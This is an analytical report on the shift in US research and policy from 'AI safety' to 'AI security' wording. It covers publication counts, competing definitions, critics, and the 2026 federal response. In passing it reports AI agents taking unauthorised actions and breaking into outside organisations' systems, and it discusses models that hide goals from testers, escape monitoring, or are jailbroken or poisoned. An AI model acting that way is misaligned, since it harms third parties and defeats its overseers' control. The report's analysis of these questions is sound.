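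The scale of the change fits the arrival of chat models better than it fits federal money. The conferences accepted 420 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023, and the eleven projects that NSF announced in October 2023 could have produced only a small part of them. Sponsors' choice of words may still explain what some groups called their work, but it doesn't explain why so many researchers started studying jailbreaks.

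How fast safety research grew depends heavily on how it is defined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted papers by keyword at six of the same conferences and put "security and safety" in one category. That category grew from 168 papers in 2020 to 641 in 2025, less than fourfold, while the count in *Whose Safety?* grew 38-fold. Keywords pick up older work on conventional systems, which was common. Prominent terms in the literature reviewed for *AI Safety for Everyone* included "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore", which the review connects with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Much of that research would fall outside a definition limited to highly capable systems. Broadly defined safety research probably grew only a little faster than the conferences themselves, while research on the safety of chat models started from almost nothing.

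The keyword count also rose fastest before the policy shift. In *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, Reuel (2025) reported an 89% increase, from 276 papers in 2023 to 521 in 2024. The count grew 23% the following year.

### When researchers wrote the 2025 papers

Many of the 2025 papers were finished before the change of government or soon after it, because conferences collect papers months before they meet. The deadlines of the three largest conferences, which supplied 61% of the papers in the 2025 count, illustrate this.

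| Conference | Papers in the 2025 count | Full papers due | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 3,703 | 1 October 2024 | Five weeks before the presidential election |
| ICML | 3,330 | 30 January 2025 | One week after Trump's order on AI |
| NeurIPS | 5,286 | 15 May 2025 | Nineteen days before AISI lost its name |
| The other seven | 7,841 | Various | |

ICLR and ICML account for 35% of the year's papers. AAAI usually meets in late winter, so researchers probably also wrote most of its 3,182 papers in 2024, which would bring the share to about half. The mid-May deadline in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* (2025) fell after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris and the new consortium agreement. But projects submitted then had often started the previous autumn or winter, and few teams would have abandoned months of experiments because of a speech. The study therefore cannot yet show whether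 researchers changed their topics in response to the federal policy shift.

Wording is easier to change at the last minute than the research itself. ICLR accepted final versions until 14 March 2025, a month after the Paris speech, and NeurIPS accepted them until 23 October, three months after the AI Action Plan. An author could have replaced "safety" with "security" in an abstract in a few minutes. The 2025 papers might therefore contain early signs of the second relabeling, but a method that sorts papers by topic would not detect them.

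These conferences take papers from companies as well as universities, and from all over the world. Silva and Oduro did not separate authors by country or employer, which makes it harder to tell what their results show about US universities. Stanford HAI counted 394 papers on responsible AI, which includes safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, from the United States in 2025 and 812 from China. In 2024 it counted 788 from the United States and 322 from China.

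The American figure fell by exactly half while the worldwide total rose by 19%. The conference deadlines make it unlikely that the new administration caused the drop. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's general lead in AI publishing. A change in how papers were assigned to countries might also explain part of such a sudden drop. If the 2025 figure is right, American universities write a minority of these papers, so even a strong reaction from them would change the world total only slightly.

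The first useful evidence will come from the 2026 conferences. ICLR's *Call for Papers* for 2026 set a deadline of 24 September 2025, after AISI was renamed and the Action Plan was published. Silva and Oduro collected papers from 2026 but left them out because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

The neatest comparison is between ICML abstracts from 2025 and 2026. The abstract deadline was 23 January in both years, and in 2025 that was the day President Trump signed his order on AI. Researchers therefore wrote the 2025 abstracts before the new policy and the 2026 abstracts after a year of it. Counting only authors at American universities would remove much of the noise from research done abroad.

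### Looking for the two terms

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count comparing papers that use "AI safety" with papers that use "AI security". Stanford HAI's AI Index comes closest, but it counts safety and security papers together. Reuel defined the joint category as protection against threats, reduction of harm from misuse, and work on "inherent safety risks like reliability concerns". The 2026 edition still combines the counts. It defines the two words separately, yet its example of safety is an industrial control system whose operators test it with simulated attacks.

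*Whose Safety?* lists the terms that safety abstracts most often used to describe harm: "harmful", "attacks", "safety", "alignment", "opaque", "outputs", "adversarial" and "jailbreak". "Security" is not among them, so many researchers evidently wrote about attacks without describing the harm as a security problem. Because the list pools six years, it cannot show whether "security" became more common in 2025.

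A proper count would not be hard to make, but it would have to exclude "national security", as in DARPA's report, and papers about protecting ordinary software. It could also miss a group that relabels its work by sending it to a different conference. Reuel warned that the AI Index probably misses many privacy papers because their authors publish at specialist meetings such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The same is presumably true of papers on attacks against AI. If a robustness laboratory moved from NeurIPS to a computer-security conference, all of these counts would miss its papers, even if its topic stayed the same.

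There is some evidence that a conference's name is a poor guide to the research it publishes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched twelve conferences for papers on AI safety or AI ethics. At SaTML, a conference on "secure and trustworthy" machine learning, 112 of the 130 papers passed their filter. Their safety keywords included jailbreaking, prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text that a model reads) and red-teaming. They told their model to exclude papers on traditional cybersecurity threats.

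Silva and Oduro compared their sorting with this earlier one, using the 4,317 papers that appeared in both. Both teams had worked with explicit definitions. Silva and Oduro had put 81% of the other team's ethics papers in their own ethics class, but only 27% of its safety papers in their safety class. They had put another 31% of the safety papers under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. A robustness group could therefore stop using the word "safety" without giving up any particular kind of research.

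### Safety, ethics and whose harms count

Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They selected 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and mapped the co-author links among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of them. About 83% of the links were between people in the same group, but 51% of these authors had written papers with keywords from both groups, so the two are less separate than they first appear.

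Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people connect the two camps is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the effect comes from co-author networks in general, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers could.

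The government removed fairness from its texts but kept robustness. If the two subjects mostly have different researchers, a shortage of money for fairness would lead some people to publish less or leave the field, and comparatively few would switch to robustness. Fairness research showed no sign of a decline by 2025. Stanford HAI counted 462 papers on fairness and bias that year, up 13%, and ethics kept its usual 5% to 7% of papers in *Whose Safety?* But the same deadlines apply, so these figures are not evidence that fairness research survived the policy shift, just as the robustness figures are not evidence that Washington encouraged robustness.

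Silva and Oduro argue that the field's definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats the white, wealthy man as if he stood for all of humanity. In their view, AI safety does the same by treating a future superintelligence or a biological weapon as a threat to everyone while classing present harm to Black people as bias, a lesser problem for other researchers to handle. They specify in advance which results would contradict their argument, such as a rise in research on racial harm alongside safety research at the mainstream conferences.

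Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. None names Black communities. Only 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of the 254 papers across all classes that focus on race, three describe the harm in safety terms.

Part of this result follows from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers, as they acknowledge. They put work on social bias in language models under ethics unless its main concern was the safety of advanced models. They offer three measures meant to be independent of this rule. The first, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on it, because the rule decides which papers are safety papers. The second compares vocabularies, but it counts "bias" and "fairness" as ethics words, and it is hard to write about racial harm without them.

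The third measure, where the papers appear, is more reliable. The three ethics conferences publish 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those on race. The four machine-learning conferences publish 76% of all the papers but 12% of those on race.

The split between safety and fairness existed in the research before the government dropped fairness, and much of it came from researchers themselves. The most persuasive evidence is a handful of papers on AI safety tools. Researchers found that filters for toxic language and some alignment training worked against minority users, especially speakers of African American English. A safety engineer in another industry would normally treat such failures in systems meant to prevent harm as part of the job, but the researchers presented the problem as one of ethics.

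Silva and Oduro also trace the movement's neglect of race to its intellectual ancestry, which they connect with eugenics, following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. That claim cannot be tested from abstracts. Many safety papers mention no people. Only 2% of those on interpretability refer to harm to anyone, probably because they are about the internal workings of models. Few papers cover the catastrophes that supposedly crowd out racial harm. Control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety total, although some of that work appears in company reports and preprints, which the study left out.

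## What researchers say about the two terms

Counting papers by subject cannot show whether researchers think "safety" and "security" mean different things. Several researchers have argued about this directly. If the words name different kinds of research, a group that changes its label but not its experiments has misdescribed its work either before or after the change. If the words overlap as much as some researchers think, a change of label shows very little about a group's work.

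### Sorting by intent

Lin and colleagues at Ohio State University published their definitions in June 2025, the month AISI became CAISI. They were probably not responding to the renaming, since they still referred to American and British "AI Safety Institutes", although Britain's had changed its name in February. They complained that researchers and officials used the two terms interchangeably, which made it hard to match a remedy to a risk.

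Some researchers define AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or working conditions are uncertain. They define AI security as the system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations and stay confidential, intact and available. A security problem therefore requires something worth protecting, a weakness, and a person who means to exploit it, while a safety problem can arise without such a person.

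Lin and colleagues pair each definition with its own tools. In their example of a message sent over a network, the checksum is a safety tool and the code made with a secret key is a security tool. For AI systems, the safety tools include training on human feedback and confidence thresholds, which withhold a system's output when its confidence is low. The security tools include filtering inputs, encrypting data and adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to resist.

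They hope that a clear distinction between the two terms will help funding agencies and philanthropies decide what to pay for. The distinction has mattered little in their own funding so far. They acknowledge two NSF grants and a "Safety Science" award from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, which helped pay for a paper that is half about security.

### The case for managing both together

A year earlier, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had argued that drawing a line between safety and security matters less than making sure no risk is neglected because of how it is classified. Its 25 authors, most of them at universities, wrote in May 2024, when AISI was six months old and President Biden was in office, so their argument was not a response to the later change of policy.

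Some researchers use "safety" for work that protects the outside world from an AI system and "security" for work that protects the system from hostile people. They also found little agreement among their colleagues about the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues had placed many security problems under safety, while some writers in the security community treated AI safety as a part of AI security.

Qi and colleagues worried that this confusion would distort policy. If academics asked for "AI safety" rules and assumed these would cover attacks, officials who had always separated the two might write rules about accidents only, leaving out attacks without anyone having decided to. One of their examples was NSF's 2023 safety programme, which excluded work on adversaries. DARPA was meanwhile paying for defences against such attacks through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception.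 In 2025 the risk was reversed. The government kept "security", the word for attacks, and dropped "safety", the word for accidents, so accidents could now be left out unnoticed.

Safety and security researchers also calculate risk differently. Someone who studies accidents can use data on past failures to estimate how often they will recur. That estimate is of little use against attackers. Someone who has learned how to cause a failure can trigger it every time, even if ordinary users trigger it only once in a million tries. Security researchers therefore plan for the worst case.

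A method can improve safety even if it fails as security. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, which found that a defence attackers had already beaten still made image classifiers noticeably better at handling ordinary image corruption. Qi and colleagues argue that training chatbots on human feedback likewise reduces accidental harm, even though the chatbots are easy to jailbreak.

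This suggests that a relabeled project's tests are better evidence than its title of whether the work has changed or only the label. A robustness group that has moved from safety to security should have switched from measuring average failure rates under unusual conditions to testing against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it.

### Seven cases and two tests

The table classifies three standard problems, the three areas DARPA first chose for AI Forge, and one kind of misuse under both ways of distinguishing AI safety from AI security. Lin and colleagues classify most of these cases themselves.

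| Case | By intent (Lin and colleagues) | By what needs protecting (Qi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Security | Security for the broken safeguard, safety for any harm that follows |
| Training data that an attacker has poisoned | Security | Security |
| A model that pursues the wrong goal | Safety | Safety |
| Interpretability | Mostly safety | Either, depending on its use |
| AI control | Mostly safety | Safety |
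| Adversarial robustness | Security | Security |
| A scam written with an unmodified chatbot | Unclear | Safety |

Jailbreaks have caused the most argument. In the standard demonstration, a researcher gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. Critics of jailbreak research often argue that the answers are too naive to pose a practical hazard. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard is a property the system is supposed to have, and that breaking it is a security failure whatever the chatbot then says. They add that practice on today's models prepares researchers for models whose answers would be dangerous.

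If they are right, the best label for the same jailbreak experiment depends on the model. "Security" fits at any level of ability, while "safety" fits better as the model's answers become more useful to a criminal. "Safety" therefore suited jailbreak papers less well in 2023 than it does now, and researchers who have since dropped the word did so as it was becoming more accurate.

Both tests put poisoned training data under security. Lin and colleagues give a medical example: if an attacker corrupts the data to skew a system's diagnoses, the hospital has a security problem, but if the system misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, the hospital has a safety problem. The patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way, and a researcher who finds wrong labels in a dataset often can't tell whether somebody planted them. A filter that removes odd-looking examples will catch both careless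 labelling and clumsy attacks. The researcher needs different methods only when a skilled attacker makes the poisoned examples look ordinary.

A model that pursues the wrong goal is clearly a safety problem under both tests, at least until it starts to work against its operators. Lin and colleagues list only people as adversaries, namely hackers, criminal organisations, governments and insiders. But a model that conceals its goal or tries to escape monitoring behaves much like a dishonest employee, and the methods for dealing with dishonest employees come from security. Researchers on AI control use those methods, so a computer-security specialist would recognise much of their work, even though its aim is safety.

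Two of AI Forge's original three areas, control and interpretability, fall mostly under safety. Only the third, adversarial robustness, is plainly AI security. DARPA's description of control is close to the standard that Lin and colleagues set for safety. They also list interpretability under safety, because people need to understand a system to debug it and hold someone responsible for it, but they note that the same methods can expose tampering.

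The programme can still be called national security research, because "national security" describes the purpose of the work, while "AI security" describes the kind of threat it addresses. For example, an army that wants to keep its vehicles from crashing needs safety engineering for national security reasons. An alignment group with AI Forge money could truthfully say that it works on national security, but it would mislead readers if it said that it works on AI security in the Ohio State sense.

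### Misuse and the limits of the test

The intent test works worst on plain misuse. If a criminal asks a chatbot for a polite letter from a bank and uses it to defraud pensioners, the harm is intended, so it isn't a safety problem under Lin and colleagues' definition. But it is also hard to call it a security problem, because the criminal hasn't attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations. Lin and colleagues place misuse where the two fields overlap, and their examples put deliberate misuse of chatbots for disinformation or malicious code under security. That is sensible, but their formal definition of security doesn't quite cover such misuse.

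Qi and colleagues would find it easier to classify the letter as a safety problem, because it harms the outside world. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Lin and colleagues cite as an example of the broad usage, also counts malicious use under safety. It uses "security" only for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's code.

The gap matters because the US government's security work on AI includes a good deal of work on misuse. When CAISI tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger is that a user gets a helpful answer, with or without an attack on the model. A university group that runs the same test could call it safety, following the international report, or security, following Commerce Secretary Lutnick, and neither choice would be evidence of its loyalties.

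Intent is also hard to establish, because a conversation log would record what users typed but not why. Qi and colleagues point out that some users give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016 after such treatment.

### How "AI security" widened

The meaning of "AI security" has also changed, which makes a switch to the term harder to interpret. *AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 agenda, describes the change. The field began with adversarial machine learning, in which researchers assumed the model was a narrow component doing one job inside a larger system. The term came to cover much more as companies turned language models into general platforms that write code and act on their own.

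The agenda's definition covers protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), testing whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, writing security standards, using AI for cyber defence, and containing AI agents that may be malicious. The last item includes work that Lin and colleagues would class as safety. The definition leaves out AI's wider role in national strategy, though according to the agenda, some people now use the term for that too.

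The writers interviewed experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities for importance. Seven more experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The priority rated most important was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The most cost-effective was a public library of security tools and guidance.

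None of the 18 priorities is devoted to adversarial robustness, where the field started. The closest is a set of specifications for red-teaming. Only one of the 12 writers, Lisa Einstein of Stanford's Hoover Institution, lists a university affiliation. A professor who renames a robustness laboratory "AI security" in 2026 would therefore be joining a field whose leading practitioners focus mostly on guarding data centres, sharing incident reports and controlling what agents may do.

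The ranking calls for some caution because red-teaming specifications came second for cost-effectiveness, and three of the writers work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security assessments to AI laboratories. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the other writers, disclosed the conflict and asked independent reviewers to look for its effects.

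"Clarify language through a standard taxonomy" ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness. The researchers suggest a shared glossary, workshops that bring safety, security and ethics researchers together, and large surveys of how people use the main terms. They also warn against settling definitions too early, because some disputes about words are really disputes about what to study.

### A survey of "reliability and security"

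In May 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) used a third label, "AI reliability and security", in *Expert Survey*. They asked researchers which work in this area would do the most good. Several of the survey team belonged to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written key papers on the topics, and 53 answered between December 2024 and early March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics. The survey listed 105 topics in 20 categories, and respondents rated only the ones they knew. For importance, they rated from one to five how far they agreed that solving the problem would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they said whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring clear progress.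 O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25.

| Topic | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
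| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyberattack ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The order of the topics means little. Forecasting would have fallen from first place to third if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it four instead of five. Across the whole list there were only about five assessments per topic, and O'Brien and colleagues left 29 topics out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. They advise readers to treat the results as a rough guide. The general preference for testing and monitoring over theory is more believable because it recurs across many topics and raters.

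By the intent test, two of the top five topics are about misuse, two are about safety, and forecasting abilities could serve either purpose. None is about protecting an AI system from attack. Work on protecting systems did badly because of its low tractability scores. Respondents gave access control 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and six of the ten largest gaps between the two scores were in cybersecurity or infrastructure security. Respondents expected a modest sum to achieve least on the topics that are most plainly "AI security", which is awkward for a university group that adopts the term and has a typical university grant.

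The survey's label covers alignment, control and interpretability, and its topics came largely from a 2024 review of problems in making language models safe. The institute had called its own related 2024 study *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. So at least one think tank seems to have changed its label for much the same subject. Its reasons are harder to judge, because O'Brien and colleagues were already consulting experts about the list of topics in October 2024, before the presidential election, and published it seven months later.

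### Critics of the words

The most thorough criticism concerns the earlier change in what "safety" means more than the later switch to "security". Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) wrote *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* in April 2025, before Lutnick renamed AISI. They work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and they accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean giving a looser meaning to a word that engineers had defined carefully.

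Khlaaf and Myers West explain that in nuclear power or aviation, a system is safe if the risk from a particular use stays below a level that society has agreed to accept. Engineers express these limits in numbers. Under the strictest of four standard grades, a protective system may fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. AI companies instead test a model's general abilities, with no particular use in mind and no publicly agreed limit. Khlaaf and Myers West say that the companies have also changed the meaning of "safety case" and "red-teaming". A safety case used to be a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for one purpose, and red-teaming in cybersecurity is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds.

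They believe that this loosening helped Vice President Vance dismiss safety as "hand-wringing". In the same passage of his speech, he praised "reliable power plants", which are reliable largely because of safety engineering. This is a good argument about the word, because a term that still meant an agreed limit on deaths would have been much harder to mock.

Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is less convincing about the research. They treat the idea that models might cause harm on their own as speculation, and an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has weakened that part of their case. They also wouldn't be satisfied if robustness groups went back to "security". They write that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards would itself lead to more national-security failures, because the two interact. For instance, a commercial model inside a military system gives an enemy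 new ways to get in.

Carvao (2025), in an opinion article excerpted by the Harvard Kennedy School, criticized the renaming of the American AISI as CAISI. He noted that the change added only one letter, but argued that it marked a turn from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public towards innovation, speed and competition. Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI supports his point about competition, because it includes tracking foreign AI, and AISI's published aims had included nothing similar. The testing of advanced models fits his account less well, because it continued.

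Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Fortune in February 2025 that Britain's renamed AI institute, with its narrower scope, risked leaving a whole range of harms unaddressed, particularly bias and discrimination.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, connect the two renamings to a technical problem. Most tests of AI models record what a model does, and a model that hides a dangerous goal during testing leaves the same record as one without such a goal. No number of these tests can prove that the goal is absent, so researchers would need to look inside the model. Yet Seth and Sankarapu, who work at the company Lexsi Labs, see governments moving away from that kind of checking. Britain and the United States renamed their institutes, and the international AI summits changed their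 theme from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026.

They concede that each change had its own cause, and three name changes in the same direction are weak evidence of a retreat. A month after they published, DARPA asked universities for methods that find the mechanisms inside a model. This research is associated with AI safety, but the programme avoids the word "safety".

### People who think the name matters little

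The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) took a position between the critics and the unconcerned. Published on 14 February, in the week of the British renaming, it objected strongly to Britain's new focus on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as fraud and cyberattacks. It argued that looking only at misuse is like worrying only about who the pilot is and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. But it said that American policymakers could copy the name, and that debating it would waste time, provided that the institute kept working on both misuse and faults in AI systems themselves.

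That condition is useful because people can check it. The misuse half has clearly survived in the United States. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which began in 2024 under AISI, were still running in May 2026 under updated agreements, alongside new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The other half is harder to see in CAISI's published tasks, but DARPA and NSF put much of it into AI Forge. The condition roughly holds for robustness and alignment researchers if one counts the whole government, not just CAISI, but it does not hold for fairness researchers.

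Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, did not mind the shift because, he told Axios in February 2025, everything done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway". Axios added that researchers and ethical hackers were already building safety concerns into their security tests, and that this work was unlikely to slow down. Sestito has a business interest in the word "security", but he also objected to dividing problems too neatly between safety and security. He said that keeping nuclear secrets out of a model is part of AI safety.

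Who directs the work may matter more than what it is called. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, by then renamed again, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although it is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department.

### First-hand testimony

Most of these arguments come from people who watched the wording change from outside. Far fewer accounts come from researchers who had to work under the new wording. Smith criticised the March 2025 consortium agreement as a scholar whose own subject it had dropped, but relied on WIRED's report for what it said. In Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), an unnamed former senior Commerce Department official who had worked closely with AISI said that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do no harm in the short term. The official, who is not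 an academic, was more concerned about losing sight of what the most powerful models can do.

Two people cannot represent a consortium of more than 280 organisations, and members who disliked the change were probably more likely to speak to reporters than those who signed without concern. The climate scientists who told Grist how they reworded their proposals gave names, the old and new wording, and the outcome of the grant. We would need similar accounts from robustness researchers to know how many of them minded losing the word "safety".

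## What changed after the AI security incidents of 2026

If universities take the word "safety" from their sponsors, they should start using it again when officials, students and donors ask for it. In 2026 some of those people did. AI companies admitted that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers, and in the autumn Tom's Hardware cited a poll in which 79% of Americans said AI safety was more important than having frontier models. The year is only a partial test of the prediction, because not everyone who wanted safer AI called it safety.

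### The incidents

In the spring, people worried mainly about what a hostile user could do with Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was strong at hacking. Morneau, in *What Claude Mythos Means for Cybersecurity Education in the AI Age*, describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an attempt to give defenders a head start. From the summer, the companies' own tests worried people more. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases in which their agents had taken unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, whose own count is above 80. About half of the cases reached outsiders, including Hugging Face and the Australian government's Medicare portal. Anthropic mostly blamed operational mistakes.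 Its models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet.

Nobody had told the agents to attack these outsiders. Like the Hugging Face attack, the other break-ins were both "safety" and "security" incidents, so a writer's choice of word depends more on the writer than on the event.

### What federal officials called the problem

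Officials were already describing their testing of AI models as national security work before the summer. In May, NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under the heading "Frontier AI National Security Testing". Chris Fall, CAISI's new director, spoke of understanding frontier AI "and its national security implications", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

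In June President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. The order's title pairs "innovation" with "security". Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a company can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and that agencies will test the model's hacking ability against classified benchmarks. University researchers without a security clearance presumably cannot check the results or try their own methods on the same tests.

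Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. CAISI therefore had no permanent director for most of the period when the companies were reporting their agents' break-ins.

The administration came closest to the language of "safety" on 29 September, when Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised to develop frontier systems safely while preserving the US technological lead, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, commission independent assessments, and set up board committees to receive the audit reports. "Safely" and "alignment" may be the reporter's words,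 but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the meeting that "we can win safely". The accord is voluntary, and ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

On the same day, Trump signed the "Super Intelligence" order, and CAISI then took a matching name, which NIST shortens to CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the same six duties that Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The list still doesn't mention "safety". An older copy of the opening sentence on Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* shows that NIST made the same substitution there. The centre's purpose did not change after the summer's accidents.

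In October NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published advice for companies whose agents misbehave during training and testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and so breaches the operator's limits. This is almost exactly what Lin and colleagues mean by a safety problem, but the agencies issued the advice as "Joint Cybersecurity Information". DARPA had also used "control" for one of AI Forge's research areas. Federal officials seem to have settled on "control" for much of the work that "safety" used to cover.

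NIST's work on AI incidents covers accidents as well as attacks. In November it published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a workshop it had held in May with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems and also "harms that arise from misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". NIST is considering whether to divide its revised guidance along these lines, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a Part B on the other harms, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part B would in effect be about safety, though not under that name. The workshop took place before the summer's disclosures and carried out an instruction in the AI Action Plan of 2025, so the incidents probably made this work more urgent but did not start it.

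NIST also involved its consortium, which includes many universities. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, members of a task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment commented on the October advice. This group was not among the six NIST announced in May. University researchers who study how to contain AI agents could therefore take part in federal work on the subject, though not under the heading "safety".

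### The centre moves toward the White House

On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said centre staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

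Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His criticism resembles the one fairness researchers made of the March 2025 consortium agreement, but it concerns who makes the decisions as well as which topics they cover.

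ABC News also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. The halt seems to apply mainly to its assessments of AI models, because the centre helped to write the October advice. The centre's web page still showed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The missing assessments probably matter more to university researchers than the missing word, because they leave researchers with fewer federal results to compare with their own.

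### What universities offered

On 9 October, Geller (2026) reported in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* that courses and professional certificates were appearing across the country, and linked the demand to the summer's incidents. The headline uses "AI cybersecurity", the subheading describes surging student interest in "AI safety", and the opening paragraph refers to "AI security education". The article is good evidence that universities are teaching more of the subject, but because it uses all three terms within a few lines, it is poor evidence of which term students or professors prefer.

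Carnegie Mellon's choice is clearer. On 19 August its Information Networking Institute announced an executive certificate called "Future of Secure AI", to begin in November. *Information Networking Institute Launches Future of Secure AI Executive Education Certificate* (Lybrand, 2026), written for the institute, presents the programme as combining the institute's teaching in information security with the university's work in AI engineering. The certificate is for current and aspiring senior leaders, who are probably thinking about protecting their organisations. The institute already taught security, so "secure" was a word it ordinarily used.

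Campus, a two-year college, announced a cybersecurity concentration on 9 July, with a course called "AI in Cybersecurity". Campus' *Two-Year College Built for Gen Z Launches Cybersecurity Program* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the college's backers. The announcement came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot have been a response to the attack. The college cited a shortage of trained workers and attackers' growing use of AI. Morneau, a dean at ECPI University who also used the term "cybersecurity", had made a similar case after Mythos, arguing that graduates must learn to evaluate AI's output critically in security work.

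The University of Texas at San Antonio won $500,000 from NSF for OpenSecCoder, a project that will teach students to find and fix security flaws in code written by AI systems. Clayton (2026), in *New funding supports AI safety research and training at UT San Antonio*, reported the grant for Texas Public Radio on 27 September. The term "AI safety" comes from the station's headline, while the project's researcher speaks in the report of attacks, defences and vulnerabilities. The station's summary uses both ideas, adding that the project should make autonomous agents "safer". Because a journalist applied the safety label to a security project, the grant does not show that the university had gone back to the older term.

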